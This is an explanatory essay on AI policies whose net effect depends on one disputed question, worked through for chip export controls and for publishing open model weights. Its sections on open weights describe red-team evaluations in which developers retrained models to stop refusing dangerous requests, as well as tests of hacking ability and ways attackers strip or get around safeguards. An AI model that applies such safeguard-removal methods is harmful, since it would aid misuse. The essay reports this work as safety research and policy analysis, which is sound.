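# AI policy when one unresolved question decides whether a measure helps or harms

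## What does it mean for a policy's sign to depend on one question?

Some AI policies would do good if a disputed question has one answer and harm if it has the other. One example is the American limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. Training and running a large AI model takes thousands of specialised processors, many of them designed by the American company Nvidia, and the US government restricts their export for national security reasons. The limits slow a rival's AI if Chinese firms cannot replace the missing chips for many years, but if they soon can, the limits give Nvidia's Chinese competitors, above all Huawei, a protected home market. *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Associated Press that the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls, and has since called its Chinese competitors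 "giants". Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, argues in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that export controls may be bad for American technological leadership. The Korea Daily's *NVIDIA AI Chip* (2026) reports that the controls are stalling Chinese AI for now but speeding up Huawei's self-reliance in the long run. Both effects can occur, in which case whether the policy helps or harms depends on which is larger.

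The *sign* of a policy is whether its overall effect is good (positive) or bad (negative), and its *size* is how large that effect is. Suppose a government pays to train fifty civil servants in testing AI systems. They might catch a dangerous flaw or nothing at all, and estimates of the benefit could differ a thousandfold, but few people would expect the training to make the world worse. The doubt is about size, and it mainly affects how much to spend. With the chip limits, the sign is also in doubt. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, a 2020 account by a large American funder, calls this "sign uncertainty", which means not knowing whether achieving a goal would do net good or net harm.

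It matters whether a policy is weak or has the wrong sign, because the usual remedies for a weak policy (more money, better staff, stricter enforcement) make a policy with the wrong sign more harmful.

In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) draw a similar distinction in statistics between the risk that an estimate has the wrong sign (a Type S error) and the risk that it exaggerates an effect (a Type M error). They warn that statistically significant results from small, noisy samples can often mislead. Evidence that a policy had an effect may therefore leave doubt about whether it helped or harmed.

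### Cruxes

A *crux* is a question whose answer would change someone's conclusion, here about whether to adopt a policy. The usage comes from the "double crux", a technique for handling disagreements from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an American organisation that runs workshops on reasoning. Two people who disagree about a statement A look for a statement B that they also disagree about, and on which A depends for both of them. The person who believes A would give it up if they came to think B false, and the other person would accept A if they came to think B true. In CFAR's example, one person favours school uniforms because they think uniforms blur class distinctions between pupils, and the other thinks they don't. Ideally, B is more concrete than A, and the two people could research or test it.

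Finding the question that a disagreement depends on does not settle the disagreement. But in *Double Crux*, Duncan Sabien, who wrote CFAR's handbook chapter on the technique, counts the exercise as a success once both people accept the same if-then statements. For example, they might agree that schools should have uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying, and should not if they don't. For the chip limits, they might agree that the limits should stay if Chinese chipmakers will remain far behind for a decade, and should be dropped if those companies are about to catch up. Two officials who accept both statements but still disagree about the limits at least know what they need to find out.

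### A model with two states

The simplest model of such a choice has one question with two possible answers and two available actions.

| | The answer is yes | The answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the policy | +100 | −60 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The units can be anything in which good and harm add up, such as lives, money, or an index of welfare. Inaction is zero by convention, because each number is the difference the policy makes compared with inaction. Inaction may still go badly.

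Let *p* be the probability that the answer is yes. The expected value of adopting the policy is the average of its two results, weighted by their probabilities:

100*p* − 60(1 − *p*) = 160*p* − 60

At *p* = 0.5 this comes to 20, so adopting beats doing nothing. The two options are equal when 160*p* = 60, that is, when *p* = 60/160 = 0.375. This is the *switching probability*: above it, adopting has the higher expected value, and below it, doing nothing does. For any gain and loss the formula is

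switching probability = loss / (gain + loss)

The switching probability depends only on the ratio of gain to loss. Doubling both leaves it at 0.375, while raising only the loss from 60 to 300 increases it to 0.75. The rule can favor adopting a policy that will probably do harm. At *p* = 0.4, harm is more likely than benefit, but adopting still has an expected value of 4 because the possible gain is larger than the possible loss.

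At even odds the policy's expected value is 20, but its actual result is either 100 or −60, so someone who follows the rule at even odds will do harm half the time. The rule has a threshold above zero only because the policy can do harm. If the bad answer made the policy merely useless, with a result of 0 instead of −60, the expected value at even odds would be 50, and the policy would be worth adopting at any probability of the good answer above zero.

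Medicine has used such thresholds for decades. A drug helps patients who have the disease and exposes the rest to its side effects, and the doctor often cannot be sure who has it. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, worked out the probabilities of disease at which a doctor should withhold treatment, order a test or treat straight away. When there is no test, the treatment threshold is 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), the formula above in other letters, where *B* is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* the net harm of treating a healthy one. Hamm (2015), in *Benefit or Harm Framing Influences People's Reported Threshold Probabilities*, a study of antibiotics for strep throat, points out that with two states and two actions, a rough estimate of the probability is good enough unless it falls near the threshold.

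### Wide disagreement, narrow disagreement

It follows that the distance between two people's probabilities is a poor guide to whether they will agree on what to do. Take one adviser who puts the chance of yes at 0.45 and another who puts it at 0.95. They hold very different pictures of the world. But both numbers lie above 0.375, the expected values are 12 and 92, and both advisers recommend the policy. Now take two who say 0.35 and 0.40. They nearly agree about the facts, and they split, since the expected values are −4 and +4. (By their own lights neither loses much if the other prevails. The actual result will still be +100 or −60.)

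*The A.I. Dilemma*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), models a split of the narrow sort with far more at stake. In the model, a society can run an advanced AI for as many years as it likes. Each year raises consumption by 10% and carries some chance of ending humanity. Running the AI a little longer is worthwhile as long as the yearly risk, multiplied by the value of a year of life, is less than the 10% growth. Jones puts that value at about six times a person's annual consumption in the United States today, so the break-even risk is 10% divided by 6, or roughly 1.7% a year.

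Jones then tries a risk on each side of that line, calling both numbers "completely made up" and using them only as illustrations. At 1% a year, and with the standard assumption that extra consumption is worth less the more people already have (logarithmic utility), the best plan is to run the AI for 40 years. Over that time consumption grows 55-fold, and the cumulative chance of extinction is one in three. At 2% a year, the best plan is to shut the AI down at once. Two forecasters who estimated the risk at 1% and 2% would probably consider their views close, but one thinks the danger is twice as great, and their estimates fall on opposite sides of the line.

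People can also disagree about a large question but agree on a measure, because the answer doesn't change that measure's sign. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* presents the shared views of writers who disagree "wildly" about AI's long-term future. Some of them expect AI to transform the world within a decade, while others expect gradual change, as with electricity. All of them want developers to disclose their safety measures and independent auditors to check frontier systems. In the table's terms, they think such measures have a positive number in both columns, so there is no switching probability to argue about.

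### Facts and values

So far everyone has used the same payoffs and disagreed only about *p*. People who agree on *p* may still put different payoffs in the table because they care about different things. The switching probability then changes, even though nobody has learned anything new about the world.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives an extreme case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He asks whether to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and counts only the interests of those now alive. He supposes that they have 40 years left on average without it, and might have 1,400 with it and the medicine it could bring. On those numbers, launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. In the two-state model, the gain is 1,360 years, the loss is 40, and the switching probability for a successful launch is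 40/1,400, a little under 3%.

Someone who also counts future generations would fill in a different table, because extinction then means losing far more than 40 years per living person. Bostrom sets that "impersonal" view aside in the paper, though he notes that his earlier work found that, on this view, even very long delays could be best if they lower the risk. In the online post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he also cautions that a verdict on timing would have to consider other important factors. The 97% is a threshold for one set of values, so a reader can reject it without disputing any of Bostrom's facts.

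Jones's model allows a more exact comparison between running the AI for 40 years, at a constant risk of 1% a year, and never starting it. Under logarithmic utility, the 40-year run has an expected utility of about 6.7, against 6 for abstaining. If extra consumption loses value faster as people grow richer (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 instead of 1), the run's expected utility falls to about 4.7, while abstaining stays at 6. With the risk unchanged, the policy's sign depends on how much one thinks a 55-fold rise in consumption is worth. How quickly people tire of wealth is partly a question of psychology and partly one of values, but more research on AI would not settle it.

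A question can be a crux even for people with different values. A person who counts only the living and a person who counts future generations might both favour a launch if they knew it would succeed, and both would refuse if they knew it would kill everyone. They disagree only when the outcome is uncertain and one accepts a risk that the other finds intolerable. Evidence could bring them to agree by moving *p*, the chance of success, past both of their thresholds. The chance of success is not a crux for somebody who thinks it wrong in principle to build a machine that surpasses human beings, because that person assigns the launch a negative value whether or not it succeeds.

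The reason people give for a position may not be what it depends on. People surveyed about capital punishment have said they would keep their view even if they turned out to be wrong about deterrence. A simple check is to ask each side what it would recommend if it knew the answer to the disputed question was yes, and what it would recommend if it knew the answer was no. If a side would recommend the same thing in both cases, the argument is about something else.

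### One question or several under one name

Whether chip limits work depends on how many restricted chips reach China anyway, how fast Huawei can improve and expand its own production, whether the Chinese government would have pushed its firms towards local suppliers regardless, and whether a shortage of chips holds back the dangerous uses of AI or mostly the harmless ones. Each of these questions has its own evidence. For example, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China, which is evidence about enforcement but not about how good Huawei's next chip will be.

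Bundling several questions into one also distorts the probabilities. Suppose a policy helps only if five things are true, and someone gives each a probability of 0.8. If the five are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.8^5, or about 0.33. With the payoffs in the table, that is below the switching probability of 0.375, so a person who is confident about every part of the case should still decline the policy. If the parts tend to be true together, the joint probability is higher, and how much higher also has to be estimated.

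In other cases, several beliefs support a conclusion but no single one is necessary. CFAR allows for someone who has "something like eight co-cruxes of which any five are sufficient". Someone who believes all eight can give up three and keep the conclusion. An opponent who disproves one has made progress but won't change the person's mind, and may wrongly blame stubbornness. Many considered views on difficult subjects probably have this structure, which is a reason to be wary of claims that a whole debate depends on one point.

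### When the one-question picture is accurate

One question can decide a policy's sign only if the policy's other effects are small or don't vary with the answer. An effect that is the same either way changes the switching probability, but the question still decides the sign unless the effect is large enough to make both payoffs positive or both negative. For example, a fixed harm of 20 would change the payoffs to +80 and −80 and raise the switching probability from 0.375 to 0.5. A fixed benefit of 70 would instead change them to +170 and +10, so the policy would help whatever the answer.

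A policy's sign no longer depends on one question alone when another unknown could have a large enough effect to reverse it. Suppose a second effect could add or subtract 110, depending on something unrelated to the first question. The overall result could then be −10 if the answer to the first question is yes, and +50 if it is no. Learning that answer would still be informative, but it would no longer determine the sign, and a further consideration could reverse the verdict again.

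The question must also be answerable, at least in principle. How much computing power Chinese factories can supply in a given year is hard to establish from outside, but it is a definite quantity. Whether an AI system that nobody has yet built would escape its makers' control may stay unknown until somebody builds it. The two sides can still assign a probability to a question like that and compare it with the switching probability, but they cannot find out the answer before they decide.

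## Does publishing model weights make the world safer or more dangerous?

A trained AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access over the internet, so they can watch for misuse and cut off customers. Other developers, such as the Beijing company Moonshot, publish their weights. Anyone can download such an *open-weight* model, run it on their own computers and retrain it, and nobody can recall the copies.

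Publishing a model's weights lets anyone run, study and modify it privately, which helps honest users and criminals alike. A hospital can run the model on patient records without sending them to another company, and a researcher can study its internal workings. An extortion gang can train away the model's refusals and use it unobserved. The unresolved question is whether a release helps defence, research and competition more than it helps attackers.

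### How the argument developed

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom thought the short-term effects of openness were mostly good, but he worried about the end of a race to advanced AI. If every developer has the same code, none has a lead that gives it time to work on safety, and a developer that slows down to be careful loses the race. He added that how one judges the long-term effects might depend on whether one counts future generations or only people alive now.

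By 2023 people were arguing about particular models, because Meta had begun to publish capable ones. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) accepted that open-source software had usually done more good than harm. But they argued that for some models expected soon, the risks of open-sourcing could outweigh the benefits, and they looked for other ways to get those benefits, such as giving selected researchers access.

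The US government considered restricting open weights and decided to wait. A 2023 executive order required the Commerce Department to report on them, and one of its agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), published the report in July 2024. The NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act.

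### Marginal risk

Much of the later debate is about *marginal risk*, the risk a release adds to what is already possible with existing tools. A model that can explain how a virus spreads adds little risk if an encyclopedia explains it equally well. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for estimating marginal risk and works through two examples.

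| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, use a model to find flaws they can exploit | Individuals and online groups make images of acquaintances or public figures |
| 2. Existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools for this | Photo editors and face-swapping programs already exist; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
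| 3. Existing defences | Layered security, and rewards for people who report flaws | Platforms can take images down, but the software is everywhere |
| 4. Added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with an open model | Large: users can tune an open model to one person's likeness, and non-experts can then use it |
| 5. Ease of defending | Defenders can use the same models, and know their own systems better | Hard: many of the models run on a phone or laptop |
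| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders will keep better access to the best tools | Models already published will stay in use |

They concluded that open models added little risk in the first case and a considerable amount in the second. So even in early 2024, the balance of harm and benefit depended on the use. They also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. Those six could still have been right about the danger, but on their own they did not show that open models had increased it. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools.

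Even a complete estimate of marginal risk is not enough to decide whether to publish, because it leaves out the benefits. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge this and also note that the method covers only kinds of misuse that somebody has already thought of.

The estimate also depends heavily on the baseline. A developer can compare a new model with web search, with a closed model whose safeguards attackers sometimes get past, or with the best open model already available. That last baseline rises with every release. Suppose ten developers each publish a model that is 5% more useful to attackers than the one before. Each can truthfully call its contribution small, but together they have made the best open model 63% more useful to attackers (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). A developer therefore also has to consider the absolute level of danger.

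### Why cyberattack and biological misuse can have opposite signs

In computer security, attackers and defenders both begin by looking for flaws. A software company can use a model to check its code for flaws before selling it, and one update can then protect millions of machines. Clem Delangue, head of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, argues that systems able to stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help defend itself during a breach. Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, calls Delangue's claim overstated, saying that hospitals can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

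The dispute is partly about how quickly security fixes reach users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment with GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Firefox's developers had published security fixes in the browser's code but had not yet sent them to users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw, so a model that speeds up both fixes and attacks may favour attackers until users install the update.

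Models help defenders less in biology, because a model that identifies a dangerous property of a virus does not supply a vaccine, which people still have to test, manufacture and distribute. But a lack of information may not be what limits attackers, since growing and spreading a pathogen may be much harder than reading about it. Kapoor and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which access to language models gave no significant improvement over the internet as a source of information for a biological attack.

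The two risks also have very different payoffs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a model's cyber abilities does 30 units of good if defenders gain more than attackers and 20 units of harm if they gain less. The switching probability is then 20/50, or 0.4. Suppose also that publishing its biological knowledge does 5 units of good if attackers cannot use it and 195 units of harm if they can. The switching probability is then 195/200, or 0.975. Someone who gives the good answer a probability of 0.6 for cyber and 0.9 for biology should expect publication to do 10 units of net good through cyber and 15 units of net harm through biology.

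A developer that publishes weights normally publishes both abilities at once. In this example, the whole release has an expected value of −5, although the cyber part alone is worth +10. If the developer could remove the biological knowledge and leave the rest intact, publishing would have a positive expected value. Whether open weights are good therefore depends largely on whether developers can separate one ability from another.

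### What an attacker can get from a published model

Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out the worst that someone could do with them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played the part of an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They rewarded the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, for complying with dangerous requests until it refused almost none, and it kept its scores on general tests. They trained one version for biology, using a web browser, specialist questions and laboratory protocols with planted errors, and another for hacking, using 264 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the player breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text.

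OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with the leading open models and with o3, a closed model that it had rated below its "High" level of danger. A model rated High in biology would give novices meaningful extra help in making known biological threats. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On further tests from SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, it roughly matched o3 on average and scored about 3 to 5 points above the open model DeepSeek R1.

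Training the model to hack barely improved its performance. Most of its failures came from general problems, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon. On simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless the researchers gave it hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither retrained version reached the High capability threshold, and OpenAI published the weights.

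This design suits the question better than counting how often the released model refuses, because refusals are easy to remove. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and most of the tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones. Wallace and colleagues also did not retrain the rival open models, which probably exaggerated gpt-oss's advance over them. They call the marginal risk small and the measurements noisy, and warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level through small increases.

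Open models have since become much better at hacking. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before the company published its weights. One test, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result applies to small, poorly protected organisations.

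The best closed models were still far ahead, reaching step 28.5 on average. The institutes also gave each model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The leading closed models achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any program on the target, for about 20 of them, while Kimi K3 achieved it for none. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

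Recent evidence on biology is scarcer. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models tested. But CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. A model that confidently gives wrong instructions would appear dangerous on that measure, even though it might be of little use to a terrorist.

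### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

Training a model to refuse a request leaves the underlying knowledge in place, and a little retraining can bring it out. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried keeping the knowledge out from the start by filtering the training text. They flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list linked to biological threats, about 8% of the total. Their strictest filter dropped every flagged document. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

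They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the filtered text and attacked them by retraining them on the removed text. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (word fragments), whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtering did not visibly harm unrelated abilities.

Leaving harmful information out of the training data did not protect against an attacker who supplies it later, for instance by connecting the model to a search engine. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of harmful material, helped against this attack. But none of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attacker who combined retraining with search. Their models were also tiny by current standards. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about 400 times as many, and a larger model may be able to work out more of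 what its developer left out.

Removing only some of the biology data from a model's training may achieve very little. OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half when it trained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without these cuts, and found no substantial difference in biology performance.

In October 2026 Moonshot applied the idea to hacking by removing material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so that the model would not extend what freely available models can do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the company's results on its own test of exploiting real software flaws.

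| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts worked by the marginal-risk standard, because they left Moonshot's published model slightly weaker at hacking than DeepSeek's instead of stronger. They did much less to limit the improvement over Moonshot's own previous model. K3.1 Pro would have gained about 57 percentage points over K3 without the cuts, which removed 9.5 of those points, or one sixth.

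Hacking may be harder to filter out than biology. Someone who can write and debug complicated programs already has many of the skills needed to break them, and OpenAI's retraining experiment suggested that its model was held back by a lack of general skill. A developer cannot filter out that skill without ruining the product. The 81% figure is also for the model as Moonshot released it, and an attacker with money could train it further. If both patterns hold up, filtering would be most useful for biology, where a mistake could do the most harm.

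### The gap between open and closed models

The harm a release can do also depends on how long attackers would otherwise have waited for an equally good open model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this by finding the first publicly available closed model to reach an open model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points, while the best closed model had 368. A closed Anthropic model had reached 337 points 93 days earlier. This lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day for every day without a better open model.

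Other measurements give longer lags, especially for hacking. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months on general ability in the first part of 2026. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short security tasks and on simulated networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an Epoch AI index that combines cyber tests. The analysis *How far behind are open models?* found a longer lag on tests whose questions are private, possibly because developers of open models tune them, deliberately or not, to the public tests.

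| Source | Ability measured | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | 3 months (2 at release) |
| Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, private tests | 8–10 months |
| UK AISI | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Cyber | 6–7 months |

All these figures are measured from the day a closed model became available. Developers may have had equally good models in private for some time before that, as Raschka notes, so open models are probably further behind the best existing model than the figures indicate.

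A short lag before other developers publish an equal model makes releasing one less harmful and withholding it less protective. Suppose an open version of today's best closed model would do 15 units of harm and 10 of good each month. If other developers would publish an equal model in 12 months anyway, releasing it now adds 180 units of harm and 120 of good, a net loss of 60. If they would do so in 3 months, releasing it now adds 45 units of harm and 30 of good, a net loss of 15. In each case, withholding the model avoids that loss. The shorter lag makes the effect smaller but doesn't change its sign, which depends on whether the monthly harm exceeds the monthly good.

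Withholding weights is more useful if defenders use the lag to prepare. UK AISI describes the lag as a window in which organisations with access to the best closed models can repair their systems before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. If repairs take six months and the lag is four, systems are exposed for two months, compared with six if the developer publishes on the first day. If the lag is only one month, withholding cuts the exposure from six months to five, which achieves little unless defenders work faster. UK AISI found that the lag in cyber abilities had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, which suggests that it is getting shorter. Kapoor and colleagues' favourable conclusion about flaw-finding depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools, so it becomes weaker as the lag shrinks.

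Developers of open models have begun to add their own short delays before releasing weights. Z.ai planned to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks may be long enough to fix one browser, but it is very little time for a hospital that updates its equipment once a year.

The effect of withholding weights also depends on who withholds them. The leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on Raschka's measure. If the United States had banned open releases, Kimi K3.1 Pro would still have been the best model available to an attacker. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

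### What would change each side's mind

People who favour publishing can point out that attackers can still misuse closed models, by tricking them or by dividing a harmful job into parts that each look innocent. Restrictions may then fall mainly on defenders, such as small companies that cannot afford the best closed models and hospitals that cannot send their data abroad. Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, also describes uses that no large company would have paid for, including speech models for the Māori language and an app that diagnoses cassava disease without an internet connection. And if the most dangerous abilities will be in open models within months anyway, defenders everywhere may be better off having them too.

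People who think publishing model weights adds little risk should change their minds if serious attacks turned out to depend on open models, for example because the developers of closed models had blocked the attackers' earlier attempts. In biology, a controlled trial could show that the added risk is not small if novices with an unrestricted open model did much better at the relevant laboratory work than novices with the internet and an ordinary closed model.

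The case for withholding weights is that developers keep control of their models and that the possible harm from release is large. The developer of a closed model can notice an attack, ban the attacker and repair a safeguard, but it can't do any of this for copies of published weights. Attacks are also getting cheap. UK AISI estimated that a long attempt on a simulated network cost $85 with a closed Anthropic model and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Even a small chance of an engineered epidemic could outweigh many useful applications.

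Someone who holds this view should reconsider if, after a powerful open release, defenders repaired flaws faster than attackers exploited them, in hospitals and town halls as well as in software companies. Evidence that filtering survives a combined attack in a model as large as Kimi K3 would remove much of the worry about biology. The case for withholding weights would also weaken if attackers could get past the safeguards of closed models about as easily as they remove those of open ones, because withholding would then protect very little.

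In computer security, evidence of this kind appears every month, because attacks are frequent and investigators can often identify the attackers' tools. In biology, the decisive evidence could be an epidemic, so both sides have to rely on laboratory trials and imperfect tests.

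## Do limits on chips slow dangerous development or speed up a rival's own industry?

Code, data and model weights are easy to copy, so a government has little hope of keeping them from a determined foreign company. Advanced chips are easier to control because they are physical goods that very few firms can make. *Compute governance* means using control of, or information about, these chips and their data centres to steer AI development. Its best-known form is export controls, such as the American limits on chip sales to China.

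*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists four properties that make computing power easier to govern than data or algorithms. It is *detectable*, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a data centre whose size and power use are hard to hide. It is *excludable*, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. It is *quantifiable*, because inspectors can count chips and measure their speed. Its *supply chain is concentrated*. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the best AI chips, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre processors.

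Export controls may help to end the concentration of chip supply. Sastry and colleagues warned that cutting China off from AI chips gives it a stronger reason to build a supply chain without American involvement. They thought this would be "incredibly challenging", but if China succeeded, the United States would be less able to govern AI through chips.

### How the losses and gains arise

The crux for export controls is whether the restricted country loses more computing power than it gains from building substitutes and using its chips more efficiently. (Whether its loss makes anyone safer also depends on whether a national lead is a good thing, which people dispute.)

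When the United States refuses a licence to export chips, the buyer has fewer chips within months. The effect on AI models appears after a year or two, because installing chips and training a model on them takes time, and only if the buyer cannot smuggle chips in or rent them abroad. Limits on chipmaking machines work more slowly, but their effects last longer because a machine bought today would have made chips for years. Restrictions that began under the first Trump administration still keep SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, from printing the finest circuits.

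Replacing American chips with Chinese ones takes time. Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia order from Huawei, which spends the revenue on engineers and factories. Demanding customers also find faults in Huawei's software, which it can then fix. Better software might take a year or two and new factories several years. Epoch AI expects Chinese versions of the most advanced lithography machines only after 2030. Once these are in place, Chinese companies may keep buying Chinese chips even if the United States lifts the controls.

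Efficiency can improve within months because a new training method doesn't require a new factory. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) suggests that the chip shortage probably prompted many of Chinese developers' published innovations. But a published method also helps American companies, which have more chips. It narrows the gap only if it helps developers with few chips more than those with many.

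### Why the sign can depend on when advanced AI arrives

Suppose, with invented numbers, that without controls a country would get 100 units of computing power in the first year, and that this supply would grow by 20% a year. Controls cut the first year's supply to 20 units, but the effort to build substitutes raises the growth rate to 50% a year.

| Years after the controls begin | Supply without controls | Supply with controls | Difference |
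|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | −80% |
| 3 | 173 | 68 | −61% |
| 7 | 358 | 342 | −5% |
| 10 | 619 | 1,153 | +86% |

The controls reduce the country's supply for a little over seven years and increase it after that. They therefore work as intended if the AI systems that matter most arrive in year 3, but backfire if those systems arrive in year 10. Suppose those are the only two possibilities, and that the value of the policy is proportional to the difference in supply. The controls are then worth having only if the probability of early arrival is above the switching probability of 86/(61 + 86), or about 0.59.

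The result depends heavily on how much the controls speed up domestic industry. If they raise growth to 32% instead of 50%, supply takes 17 years to catch up with what it would have been without the controls, and in year 10 it is still 48% lower. Two people with the same expectations about AI can therefore disagree about the controls because they disagree about how much domestic chip production will grow in response.

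The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) asks how quickly transformative AI will develop and what China's chip industry will look like by then, contrasting a "short-term" scenario of two or three years with one of a decade or more. Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman wrote in January 2026 that many decisions about chip controls depend on how close one thinks superintelligence is. Sullivan called the decision to sell China better chips "nuts", but an article from the think tank Brookings that cites the pair argues that the decision may be right if superintelligence is not imminent.

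### What Washington and Beijing did

Since October 2022 the United States has banned sales to China of AI chips as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 design. Nvidia responded with weaker chips that met the limits, including the H20. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. On 8 December 2025 it announced it would also allow sales of the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power.

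In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire estimates that if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would acquire more computing power that year than it could make for itself in any year until 2028 or 2029.

Sales on that scale never happened. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China admitted its first H200s in August, approving imports case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that American licences allowed ByteDance and Tencent up to 100,000 chips each, but most of these had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter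 and then stopped shipping them, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If each chip cost $25,000, Nvidia sold fewer than 100,000 that quarter.

The Chinese government had been refusing most H200s. In Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), the Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise explains that it would rather build demand for China's own chips. McGuire had called China's earlier refusal of H20s "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. That is harder to believe now that China has been offered better chips and has refused most of them, although it may be holding out for newer ones.

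The refusals weaken one objection to the controls, that they give Huawei a protected market. If Beijing protects that market anyway, lifting the controls would not bring Nvidia's customers back. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* argues that China knows the United States could cut it off at any time, so it will keep subsidising its own industry whether or not Washington relaxes the rules. A critic can reply that China learned this from the controls. Even if imposing them in 2022 sped up Chinese self-reliance, though, lifting them in 2026 might not slow it.

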